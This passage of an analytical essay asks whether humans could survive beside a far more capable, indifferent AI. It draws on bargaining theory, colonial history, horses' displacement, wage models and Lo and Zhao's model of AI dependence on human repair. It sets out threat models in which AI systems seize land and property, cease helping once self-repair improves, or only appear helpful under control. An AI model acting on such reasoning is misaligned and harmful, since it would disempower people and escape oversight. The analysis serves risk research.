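This is a good reason not to assume that every misaligned AI would attack at the first opportunity. It is weaker as a guarantee against attack, because the worker in the comparison owns almost nothing, whereas people currently own nearly all the world's land and power plants. People could also build a rival AI, so they would be more of a threat than the worker.

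Even if the AI did compromise, the terms could be terrible for humans. In the bargaining table above, an AI that was 99.9 percent sure of winning and expected to lose 1 percent of the prize by fighting would concede at most 1.1 percent. Everyone alive would need roughly 4 percent of the world's land to live at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre.

Barnett replies that a tiny share of an enormous total could still make everyone rich. If output grew a thousandfold, 1.1 percent of it would be 11 times what the world produces today. That would be a very good outcome, but people would have to survive until then. While the AI's industry was still confined to Earth, 1.1 percent would not feed them, and the AI's need for land and electricity would be most urgent. By the time the small share was enough for people to live on comfortably, they would probably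 have even less power to insist on it.

### How weak states have fared

States have bargained under the threat of war for centuries, and many weak ones have survived. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal, in *State Death* (2007), counted about 200 states that existed at some point after 1816. Roughly a third of them lost their independence, most through violence. States rarely died violently after 1945.

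Weak sides also win wars more often than their resources suggest. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft compared wars since 1800 in which one side had far more soldiers and people than the other. He halved the stronger side's total to allow for its other commitments, and included a war only if that side still had at least a five-to-one advantage. The stronger side won 71 percent of these wars overall, but its success rate fell over time:

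| Period | Wars won by the stronger side |
|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 88% |
| 1850–1899 | 80% |
| 1900–1949 | 65% |
| 1950–1998 | 45% |

At ten to one, a 29 percent chance for the weaker side corresponds to an m of about 0.4, so fighting was not very decisive. The last row doesn't fit the contest function if effort is proportional to resources, because the weaker side should never win more than half the time. The most likely explanation is that effort wasn't proportional. The United States used only part of its strength in Vietnam, where its own survival was not at stake, and could end its losses by withdrawing.

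These percentages probably overstate weak states' chances in general, since states with no hope of winning often surrender without a war and so never enter the data. The percentages also come from contests between humans, in which both sides had similar intelligence and the weaker side could copy the stronger side's weapons.

A weaker state can save a lot by fighting even if it loses, as Finland did against the Soviet Union. Before the Winter War of 1939, Stalin demanded territory that included some small islands near Leningrad. Fearon suggests that the Finns refused partly because they didn't trust him to stop there. The Soviet Union had about 45 times Finland's population. Finland lost the war and about a tenth of its land, but kept its independence. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had let Soviet troops set up bases in the autumn of 1939 instead of fighting, and the Soviet Union annexed all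 three the following summer.

Fearon also thinks that even a losing war can be worthwhile if it earns a reputation for being hard to subdue. That reputation only helps those who survive. Finland could lose the war and bargain again the next year, but humanity might not be able to bargain again after losing to an AI.

### Colonial conquest

Colonial wars are closer to the case in which the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. By a common estimate, Europeans and their descendants controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 percent by 1914. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 opponents and lost about 50 of its own men. An army that can win with so few losses has little reason to make concessions to avoid a battle.

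Conquerors also broke many of the bargains they made. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 Spaniards captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who paid for his release with a room full of gold. They kept the gold and executed him the next year. In 1868, the United States signed a treaty reserving the Black Hills for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. The Sioux had won the treaty by fighting well, but within a decade the land was more valuable to the United States and the Sioux were less able to defend it.

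*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples in North America* (2021), by Justin Farrell and colleagues, compared the historical and present-day lands of tribes in what is now the contiguous United States and found a loss of almost 99 percent. The Native American population also fell, from several million before European contact by most estimates to about 237,000 in the 1900 census. Disease caused much of that decline, so it doesn't reflect military power alone.

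Most conquered peoples survived, though some, such as the Beothuk of Newfoundland, did not. In the 2020 census, 9.7 million people in the United States identified as Native American or Alaska Native, alone or together with another race. They had recovered from low numbers, which meets the ecological test for coexistence, but their ancestors had spent generations on a remnant of their land with little influence over their own affairs.

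The bargaining model doesn't fully explain that survival, because by 1900 Native Americans could no longer make war expensive for the United States. Colonial powers often wanted the labour and taxes of the people they ruled, and some of their citizens objected to killing them. The conquerors also needed the same air, water and climate as the conquered.

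## Trade and the cost of keeping the weaker side alive

An AI might want human labour, as colonial powers often did, even if it could do every job better than any person. People who expect this usually appeal to comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain trade between countries.

### What comparative advantage proves

In the usual version of Ricardo's example, England needs 100 hours to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine. Portugal needs 90 hours for the cloth and 80 for the wine. If each country makes one unit of each, England works 220 hours and Portugal 170. If instead England makes two units of cloth, Portugal makes two units of wine, and they swap one for one, both end up with the same goods, but England works 200 hours and Portugal 160.

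Portugal gains from trade even though it is better at making both goods, because every hour it spends making cloth is an hour it could have spent making wine, where its lead is larger. By the principle of comparative advantage, two parties with different relative strengths can both do better by trading than by living apart. The principle assumes that both parties exist, keep what they own and can refuse a bad deal.

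Gains from trade don't prove that either side can make a living. Suppose the English worked 1,000 times more slowly, so that a unit of cloth took them 100,000 hours and a unit of wine 120,000. Trading a unit of cloth for a unit of wine would still save them 9 percent of their labour, but a worker working 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years to make one unit of cloth. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human work. Barnett argues that comparative advantage may guarantee people a job, but the pay can be too low to buy food.

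The principle also compares trade with isolation, not with conquest. Europeans could have grown richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but as Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the labour of Native Americans wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on.

### The survival condition

Suppose an AI could put all of Earth's land and energy to use, and measure everything in energy per year:

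- V is what the land and energy yield.
- s is what people use up by staying alive.
- b is what human work saves the AI, or the energy its machines would otherwise spend on the same jobs.
- C is what the AI would lose by taking everything by force, spread over the years that follow.
- y is what the AI pays people if it trades with them, in wages and rent together.

People can live on trade only if y is at least s. Trading leaves the AI with V + b − y, while seizing everything leaves it with V − C, so it prefers trade only if y is less than b + C. Some level of payment meets both requirements only if

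b + C > s

Suppose people need 100 to live, their work saves the AI 30, and the AI would lose 50 in a seizure. The AI then prefers trade only if it pays less than 80, which isn't enough for people to live on. If it would lose 90 in a seizure, that limit rises to 120, so any payment between 100 and 120 works.

People who own nothing have a harder time surviving through trade, because they can't charge rent and nobody will pay them more than their work saves. If that saving, b, is less than the cost of keeping them alive, s, they starve even if nobody attacks them.

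The value of s depends on what else the AI could do with the land that feeds people. At the population density of Bangladesh, each person has about 770 square metres. By Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure for sunlight, solar panels on that land would generate about 430 kilowatt-hours a day at 20% efficiency. One day's electricity would run a one-kilowatt robot for 18 days, and few people could do as much work in a day as the robot could in that time. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which farmland earns more under solar panels and machinery than under crops, and most of the remaining people eventually starve.

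New technology could also reduce the energy needed to feed people. If machines could turn electricity into food at 5 percent efficiency, a person would need about 50 kilowatt-hours a day instead of 430. But s can't fall below the 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day that a human body uses, whereas b and C could both fall close to zero as machines improved.

### Whether a busy AI would hire people

Peter Salib, whose proposal for AI property rights depends on trade staying worthwhile, thinks b could remain high. He explains why with an example in the podcast episode AXRP *44* (2025). Alice, the best tax lawyer in the world, bills $2,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because the half hour she saves is worth $1,000 to her.

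Salib then imagines an AI that wants above all to find prime numbers. Any computer chip it uses to sweep the floor around its servers isn't finding primes. The better it gets at finding them, the more it gains by hiring a human to sweep, so trade lasts longer with a more capable AI.

Salib seems to miss an important difference between Alice and an AI. Alice has a fixed number of hours, but the AI can build a simple sweeping robot that doesn't need its best chips. The robot and the human both use energy that could have gone into finding primes. If the robot uses less, the AI should choose the robot, no matter how valuable primes become. Salib's argument works best during a shortage of robots, which could last for years but probably not forever.

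Salib calls his example a toy and agrees that wages could fall below subsistence. He also accepts that explaining a task to a person might be more trouble than it is worth.

His other example is Guatemala. The United States could seize its natural resources with no serious military obstacle, but it buys coffee from Guatemalans instead. The survival condition suggests that this works because Guatemalans produce more than they need to live on and Americans couldn't replace them with workers who need far less.

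### What happened to horses

Horses had a comparative advantage over engines in some jobs, but that did not save most of them. According to census figures in Southeast AgNet (2026), American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 4.1 million in 1954, a fall of 84 percent. The number of tractors rose from about 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million over the same period.

Horses could offer little resistance, so C was close to zero and their survival depended on whether their work was worth more than their feed. By the usual estimate, around a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules in 1920. Once a tractor could plough a field for less than the cost of feeding a team, farmers had little reason to breed more horses.

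*Learning (more) from horse employment history* contrasts the earlier canals and railways, which left horses plenty of work, with the internal combustion engine, which eventually replaced them in nearly every job. Even if new machines make human workers more productive for a long time, that would therefore be weak evidence that the next machines will too.

Sherrinford (2024) argues in *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* that horses are not a counterexample to Ricardo's theory, because it never applied to them. Horses did not choose to trade with their owners and could not leave, whereas Ricardo's countries can always make their own cloth and wine instead of trading. Sherrinford imagines a dictator of England conquering Portugal. The dictator would still have each country make what it makes best, but the Portuguese would have to work for him or die, and whether they benefited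 would depend entirely on what he wanted.

Sherrinford concludes that the theory can't show that people would be safe with a superintelligence that could take their resources or force them to work. That seems right, but freedom alone would not have saved horses either, because a free horse with no land would still have had to buy hay with what it earned by pulling a plough.

Horses never died out in the United States. One reader of Sherrinford's essay puts their number at 4.5 million at its lowest, in 1959, and about 6.65 million now. Counts differ, partly because some include mules or leave out horses kept off farms. Farmer Mac's *Pasture Prime* reports that people now keep horses for pleasure as well as for practical work, but an indifferent AI would have no such reason to keep people.

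In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok gives three reasons why people would fare better against AI than horses did against engines. First, engines could replace horses almost perfectly, but AI can't replace people so completely. Second, people can use new technology and equipment to become more productive. Third, people own the AI systems and will spend the profits on things that other people make. The first two reasons weaken as AI improves. The third could last much longer, but only while people remain the owners.

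### Models with scarce land and energy

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, puts humans and machines in the same economic model. Each kind needs a certain amount of output to maintain its numbers, s_h for a human and s_m for a machine. It multiplies if it gets more than that and declines if it gets less. In the simplest version, total output is

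Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

T is the fixed supply of land and energy, and α is the share of output that goes to its owners. L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are the amounts of work that one human and one machine do. The two kinds of work add together, so either can replace the other.

If machines spend what they earn on building more machines, their numbers grow until each earns only s_m. A human, who does A_h/A_m times as much work, then earns

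w = s_m × A_h/A_m

Human wages are enough to live on only if a person does at least as much work as a machine per unit of resources consumed. If a machine did ten times a person's work on half the resources, human wages would be a twentieth of subsistence.

Korinek also has a more general result. As machines keep improving, human wages and numbers fall towards zero unless at least one of these is true:

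- People keep all the property, and machines have none.
- Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into what people consume.
- Machines need something that only human labour can provide, such as certain kinds of maintenance.

Korinek rejects the idea that an economy needs human customers, since machines could produce goods for other machines.

Barnett's model adds ordinary equipment, such as factories and railways, which AI workers could also build. If workers and equipment both multiply by a factor x while land stays fixed, wages change by a factor of x^(−c), where c is land's share of income. The table shows wages as a percentage of their starting level if technology does not improve:

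| Growth in workers and equipment | Land's share 5% | Land's share 10% | Land's share 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 71% | 50% | 13% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 25% | 1.6% |

Better technology could easily outweigh the smaller falls, so Barnett thinks wages may rise for many years after AGI arrives. But productivity can't grow forever, because even 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply it by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century.

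In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, the economist Trammell shows how much such predictions depend on their assumptions. When machines only become more numerous and generally better, full automation reliably lowers wages only if natural resources run short and machines are nearly perfect substitutes for people. Without a shortage, adding robots is like adding both people and tools, which need not lower wages. Trammell thinks the shortage has only a weak effect at present, because only a small share of output is spent on natural resources.

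He also describes how wages could collapse without any shortage. If production without people improves much faster than production with them, investors will move equipment away from human workers, making those workers less productive.

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) predicts that wages collapse once machines can do every task, and that fixed supplies of minerals or land make the outcome worse. Trammell objects that its estimate of where wages would settle depends on an arbitrary choice about what to hold constant, and reports that Korinek agreed nothing in particular justified that choice.

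*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) has the most favourable result for wages. In its model, wages settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and on average they are higher than before AGI. Labour's share of total income still falls to zero, because computing power keeps growing and the human workforce doesn't. But Restrepo assumes that computing power can grow without limit, so data centres never have to compete with farms for land.

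The price of replacing a person with AI may also fall far before it settles. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If AI could do a $100,000 job for the same price today and that trend continued, an employer would pay a person at most about $7,700 for the job after one year and $600 after two. Physical work would probably hold its value longer, since the figures come from tests of mathematics, science and games.

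People also supply savings that pay for new machines. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when automation can continue without these savings because machines and AI labour bring in enough income to pay for more of both. They call this point breakaway. Wages can rise or fall before then, depending on how easily AI labour replaces human labour. Investors who look ahead may start relying less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful to them.

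None of these models predicts starvation soon. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, total output is 32 percent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, and wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower, while other wages grow faster.

### Living on property

People whose labour was worth nothing could still live on rent and investments. *Life after work* (2025) compares this future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens receive a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month. If AI workers made the world far richer, even a small retirement fund might be enough to live on comfortably. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who wrote the paper, run Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, so they have a stake in this view. They concede that people with no capital might starve, but expect welfare programmes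 to prevent this in rich democracies.

Owning land also protects people from rising land prices, since the rent they receive rises too. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy in which automation makes some goods very cheap while land stays scarce. In the model, each person's share of land use is a weighted average of their share of other purchasing power and their share of land ownership. With equal weights, a group that owned a tenth of the land and had almost no other income would use about a twentieth of it.

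The group would rent out the rest to pay for other things. If it sold land instead, its income would shrink. Owners who sold 1 percent of their remaining land each year would have 37 percent of their original land left after a century. A ban on selling land to AI systems could prevent this, though it would also block sales that people wanted to make.

Demand for human services could spread property income more widely among people, but it couldn't replace that income. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. But an indifferent AI would have no use for these services. When one person pays another for a sermon, the money stays among humans, and humanity as a whole still has to pay for its land and energy with something the AI values.

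Property income also gives the AI a reason to seize the property. If human labour saves it nothing, the survival condition becomes C > s, so people can live on rent only if taking their property would use up more resources than keeping them alive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites a similar worry from Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, that people might be unable to afford necessities and too weak to defend their property rights.

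The economist Robin Hanson (2009) gives perhaps the best reason to expect C to stay high. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares people living among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care mainly about whether the country respects their property. He argues that if robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with people, humans could live well on their "retirement income". As Barnett has also argued, robbing people would weaken a law that protected the robots too.

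A legal system can protect some owners reliably while robbing others. American settlers did not conclude from the seizure of the Black Hills that their own farms were at risk. AI systems might similarly respect each other's property but not humans', particularly if they could easily tell the two apart. A single AI, or many copies with the same goal, might not need property law at all.

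## When the stronger side depends on the weaker for its upkeep

Trade with humans saves an AI some of the energy it would otherwise spend on the same work. But if only people could do some essential job, such as repairing the AI's chips, the AI would eventually stop working without people. Even an AI indifferent to human welfare would then have a strong reason to keep some people alive. The writer Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat us kindly because they would depend on us.

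### Mutualism and how it breaks down

Biologists call a relationship mutualism if both species gain from it, as bees and flowers do. In the Lotka-Volterra equations, each mutualist has a negative effect coefficient, because it speeds up the other's growth instead of slowing it. If each species limits itself at a strength of 1 and has an effect of −0.5 on the other, both settle at a population of 2, twice what either would reach alone.

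Now suppose the strong species begins to harm the weak one while still gaining from it, so that a₂₁ changes from −0.5 to 0.5. The weak species falls to 0.4 and the strong one to 1.2. The strong species as a whole is worse off, but natural selection can still favour the change because it acts mainly on individuals. An individual that takes from its partner without giving back keeps what it would have given, while the rest of its species shares the damage.

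According to *Towards a Systematic View on Cybersecurity Ecology* (2015), models of this type predict that mutualism can easily become parasitism when conditions change. Plants, for example, often supply less sugar to the fungi on their roots once fertilizer provides the phosphorus the fungi used to bring. Similarly, an AI that learned to repair itself would no longer need people for that work and might do less for them in return.

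### Helping people as insurance

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when natural selection among AI systems would favour those that help people. The individuals in their model are AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. Instances that share a policy, such as the copies of one model family, form a lineage. In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts three months to a year, an instance can either spend everything it earns on making more copies or give up a fraction c of its earnings to provide a service to humans. Lineages differ in the share of their instances that help.

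In a fraction p of cycles, a shared failure stops every instance at once. A flaw in software that all of them use might cause this, or a cut in the supply of energy or chips. In 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand. After a shared failure, each lineage can restore some instances itself, at a rate h_A, and people can restore others, at a rate h_H for each instance they choose. People choose a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. They never make a mistake when s is 1 and choose at random when s is 1/2.

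Nothing in the model plans ahead. Lineages that grow faster in the long run simply become more common. Let p be 0.02, c be 0.10 and s be 1, with no self-repair and with people restoring each chosen instance once. A lineage then faces an average of one shared failure in 50 cycles:

- If none of its instances help, the failure destroys it.
- If all of them help, people restore every one, but the lineage makes 10 percent fewer copies in each of the other 49 cycles.
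- If 20 percent help, the lineage makes only 2 percent fewer copies in each normal cycle but loses 80 percent of its instances in the failure. After 50 cycles it is about 13 times as large as the lineage in which all instances help.

Helping therefore works like an insurance premium. When people offer restoration and nothing else, selection favours a helpful share of

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

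where r = 2s − 1. If the formula gives less than 0 or more than 1, the share is 0 or 1.

- The first term is the value of the insurance. It rises when failures are common and falls when helping is expensive.
- The second term subtracts for human mistakes. Unhelpful instances that people restore anyway get the insurance without paying for it.
- The third term subtracts for self-repair, which replaces human repair. The ratio h_A/h_H compares the two.

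Both subtractions are larger when r is small. This number is the difference between a helpful instance's chance of restoration and an unhelpful one's, so it measures how much an instance gains by helping. The table shows the favoured share when p is 0.02 and c is 0.10:

| Self-repair divided by human repair | People choose with 100% accuracy | 95% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 14.6% | 7.8% |
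| 0.05 | 15.1% | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.10 | 10.2% | 3.7% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |

AI can lose its incentive to help people long before it stops needing them. Even with perfect accuracy, the helpful share reaches zero once the ratio passes about 0.20, when people could still restore almost five times as many instances as a lineage could by itself.

If people choose at random which AIs to maintain, selection favours those that don't help people, however much AI depends on human upkeep. Helpful instances might make humanity richer and better at repairs, but rival lineages would benefit just as much without spending resources on helping.

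People could also reward helpful instances in normal cycles, such as with extra chips. If the reward is a fraction B of what an instance normally earns, and rB is at least c, selection favours lineages in which every instance helps, however well they can repair themselves. At 95 percent accuracy, the reward must be about 11 percent of normal earnings. But such rewards are close to ordinary trade, and people could pay them only while they owned something worth about a tenth of all that AI earned.

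### How much help people would need

In the model, helpful instances speed up human population growth and unhelpful ones slow it down. Both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If they can grow without limit, humans survive in the long run only if the helpful share is above

β₋/(β₊ + β₋)

Here β₊ is the good a helpful instance does and β₋ is the harm an unhelpful one does. A required share of 10 percent means a helpful instance does nine times as much good as an unhelpful one does harm. If the two were equal, the required share would be 50 percent, more than any in the table.

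Suppose a favoured share of 10 percent is just enough for humans to survive. With perfect accuracy, the share drops below that once self-repair passes about 0.10 of human repair. If AI can also outgrow humans unaided, humans then die out in the model, even though some instances still help them.

That condition is easy to meet. A lineage that grows by half in each normal cycle becomes more than 400 million times larger over 49 cycles, so it could outgrow humans even if each shared failure left only one in 100 million of its instances.

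Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of parameters, all with no self-repair. Selection favoured enough help for humans in 2.4 percent of them, and no help at all in 92 percent. Adding a reward of 20 percent in normal cycles raised the first figure to 36 percent. Choosing more favourable ranges for four parameters at once raised it to 99.7 percent, so the results depend heavily on numbers nobody has measured. Lo and Zhao point out that these percentages are not probabilities of real outcomes.

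### How dependence erodes

A lineage can invest in repairing itself. In the example, a lineage with a 20 percent helpful share gives up 2 percent of its resources as insurance, and each unit gains it r × h_H/c = 10 units of human repair. If technology improves until a unit spent on self-repair gains more than 10, selection favours moving the whole 2 percent to self-repair. The favoured helpful share then falls from 20 percent to zero in one step. Better repair technology might therefore have no visible effect on how AI treats people until it suddenly had a large one.

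Dependence can also fade without new technology, because a fixed number of technicians can do less for each machine as machines multiply. Suppose self-repair starts at 1 percent of human repair, so that the favoured share is about 19 percent. If the AI population grows tenfold, the share falls to about 10 percent, and if it grows 21-fold, to zero. A population that grows by nearly half each cycle would reach 21-fold in about eight cycles, or two to eight years. Some kinds of repair, such as a software patch that can fix every copy at once, don't become scarce this way.

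People may also stop rewarding helpful systems, because finding out which ones help takes effort and those who make no effort share the benefits. Lo and Zhao model careful and careless people as two inherited types. In their example, if careful people are always right and careless ones choose at random, more than 71 percent of people must be careful before selection favours any help from the systems. If everyone benefits equally, careful people make the extra effort for no extra benefit, so they have fewer descendants and gradually disappear. If they keep enough of the benefit for themselves, carefulness can sustain itself once it is common.

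Inheritance seems the wrong mechanism here, since people can change which software they use within days. A few companies make most of the decisions about which AI systems to restart. They could coordinate more easily than billions of individuals, but they have commercial reasons to restart whichever systems earn the most. The free-rider problem is real, but governments have solved similar ones, for instance by paying food inspectors.

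Lo and Zhao also find that direct human control over which systems can replicate may favour systems that are helpful or systems that only appear helpful. They find that the effects of this control can fade once it ends.

### What complete dependence guarantees

In the model, AI can't drive the human population to zero if it can't repair itself at all and people's capacity to repair it shrinks with their numbers. As people become fewer, each shared failure destroys more of the AI population. AI then does less harm, and people can recover. In one simulation, selection favoured a helpful share of 20 percent, but humans needed 32 percent. The human population declined until AI collapsed. Humans then recovered, and AI began to grow again.

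People in this simulation survive even though AI never helps them enough, but the model guarantees only that their numbers won't reach zero. The population could still fall to a few thousand, and the model leaves out Allee effects, which might keep so small a population from recovering. The guarantee also requires self-repair to be practically zero, since a lineage that kept one instance in 100 million could still outgrow humans.

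When AI can do more of its own repairs, the outcome can depend on luck. A larger human population can do more repairs. That favours more help, which lets the population grow further, but the process can also run in reverse. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from one starting point with different sequences of failures. In 52 percent of them, the helpful share passed the required level within ten human generations. In one run that ended well, five shared failures in the first human generation protected people by slowing AI's growth. One run that ended badly had only one shared failure in that generation.

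### Selection without foresight

The AI population in these simulations destroys the people it depends on because none of its members foresees the result. An AI that planned ahead would have a reason to keep its repairers alive even if nobody rewarded it. It would also have a reason to develop self-repair before a failure made the need obvious. Planning therefore probably gives people more protection while the AI depends on them, but also ends that dependence sooner.

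Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that an AI population is self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. AI systems that killed everyone before reaching this point would eventually die out too. An AI's good behaviour before then is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

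Cotra adds that AI systems might take control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Dependence gives an AI a reason to keep its workers alive, but not necessarily to leave them free or to look after anyone else.

Lo and Zhao's numbers also depend on instances acting independently. If all the instances in a lineage act alike in each cycle, selection favours lineages that always help or never do. In the example, it favours never helping once self-repair passes about 0.6 percent of human repair, instead of about 20 percent. Copies of one model might well act alike, although an AI that planned could assign a fifth of its copies to helping.

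Selection in the model is also slow. In simulations of what happens after human control ends, AI populations typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles, or roughly 300 to 1,300 years, to get close to the favoured share. Developers can retrain a system much faster. Their choices about what to build, and the plans of capable systems, will probably matter more this century than this kind of selection.

Lo and Zhao also assume the harm and benefit to humans rather than explain them. In their model, unhelpful instances harm people by definition, although AI systems today earn much of their money by doing what customers want. The harm also depends only on the ratio of AI to people, so doubling both would leave it unchanged, even though the waste heat and the demand for land would double. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, which seems right.

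### Models that assume mutual benefit

In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) assumes that humans and AI help each other grow. The simulations track human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to domination by AI, and 7 percent to a state in which both sides gained little. The starting level of AI development mattered most. Low and moderate levels usually led to coexistence, while high levels led to domination.

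These percentages depend on the starting points and strengths of mutual benefit that Chakraborty chose. The strengths also stay fixed during a simulation, so the simulations leave out the main danger in Lo and Zhao's model, which is that AI learns to manage without people.

Chakraborty concludes that both too much and too little governance are harmful. Coexistence scored 0.99 with moderate governance, 0.32 with none and 0.35 with too much. But the score counts AI development as part of successful coexistence. Excessive governance held AI back and did not let it dominate, an outcome that people concerned mainly with human survival might accept.

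Edhan and Hellman describe a financial form of dependence, in which workers' savings pay for more automation. If automation cuts wages too quickly, it also cuts those savings and can stall. As with an AI that can't repair itself, harming people slows the process that causes the harm, but only while the dependence lasts. In Edhan and Hellman's model, it ends when automation no longer requires workers' savings.

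### How much AI still relies on human labour

AI systems run on hardware that often fails. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, would have a failure about every 30 minutes. Software can fix some of these failures. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and could fix 73 percent in a separate study of 256 GPUs.

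*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training run on 32,000 GPUs in which hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions. Automatic systems can detect and remove faulty servers, but people often have to investigate numerical errors by hand.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If they all needed it and broken servers were removed but never repaired, half the hardware would be out of use within about one to three years.

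None of these figures measures h_A/h_H, because Lo and Zhao's model concerns failures that stop every copy at once, and recovering from one failed server is much easier when thousands of others are still running.

Robots are starting to do some of the physical work. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* (2026) reports that the robots switch equipment off and on and handle network connections. One worker feared that they could replace 80 percent of the human work, but that figure is a guess, and the remaining 20 percent might be the hardest to automate. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that even a "lights-out" factory, with nobody regularly on the floor, still involves human work.

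Expansion also requires people. Killian (2026), in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, reports that a shortage of skilled workers could slow the construction of data centres. Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett (2026), in *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*, report that the projects are also raising wages in the skilled trades. Making chips requires mines, chemical plants and factories, each with its own workers and suppliers.

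In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robotics, disagree about how long AI will depend on humans for its upkeep. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it within 20 years at less than 10 percent, and his median estimate is 50 years.

Lee argues that making a robot cheap and durable is much harder than making one that works. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is no substitute for a person who can work for decades. Six years ago he saw delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. He also points to unwritten knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

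Cotra replies that chip factories are struggling to meet AI companies' demand, so companies will have strong financial reasons to train AI on what the factories' workers know. More capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee's examples are good evidence that physical industries change slowly under ordinary conditions, but weaker evidence about a world in which AI does much of the engineering. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI systems could design robots and manage the human workers who build them, which would speed up the transition.

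Dependence could also stop protecting most people well before AI systems stopped needing humans altogether. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, or at most roughly 1 percent of humanity. Those workers rely on farmers, doctors and many others, but probably not on everyone.

She also asks about an intermediate stage, in which an AI directs unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. He expects it to take far more than a few thousand people, because someone has to be at each mine and telephone pole to do the 1 percent of the work that machines can't. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough. She warns that an AI could then rely on a small number of people, whether coerced or willing.

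*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) likewise predicts that dependence will decline in stages, and describes a mostly machine-run industry in space as possible within decades to a century. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of AI production and track how many people it needs. Without that count, it is hard to tell how quickly the need for people is falling.

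## Several powerful agents instead of one

An AI that no longer needed people might still have to take other AIs into account. If several developers built very capable systems at about the same time, each AI would have to consider how its rivals would respond before it took anything from humans.

Whether several powerful AIs would be safer for people than one depends partly on whether people need at least one friendly AI or no hostile ones. Suppose there are five AIs, each with an independent 20 percent chance of being hostile to people. The chance that at least one is friendly is 99.97 percent, but the chance that at least one is hostile is 67 percent. Five AIs would therefore be much safer than one if a single friendly AI could protect people from the rest, but much more dangerous if a single hostile AI could do fatal damage whatever the others did. If all five were copies of one model,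 they might well all be friendly or all be hostile, which would bring the risk back to about 20 percent.

### What decides whether one AI dominates

Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, argued over whether one AI could suddenly pull far ahead of all its competitors. In a post from November 2008, Hanson listed 15 factors that affect how far the best of several competing firms will lead the others. Some of them also suggest how people would fare among competing AIs:

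| Factor | Effect on the leader's advantage | Would it help people? |
|---|---|---|
| Niche density: each competitor can adapt to a different niche | All may survive | Only if some niche suits people and no AI wants it |
| Interdependence: competitors need inputs from each other | Smaller, because suppliers gain too | Only while people supply something |
| Information leaks | Smaller, because others copy the leader | Hardly, since people can't copy an AI's improvements into their own brains |
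| Anti-trust: others act together to stop a few from winning too much | Smaller | Only if the others also protect people |
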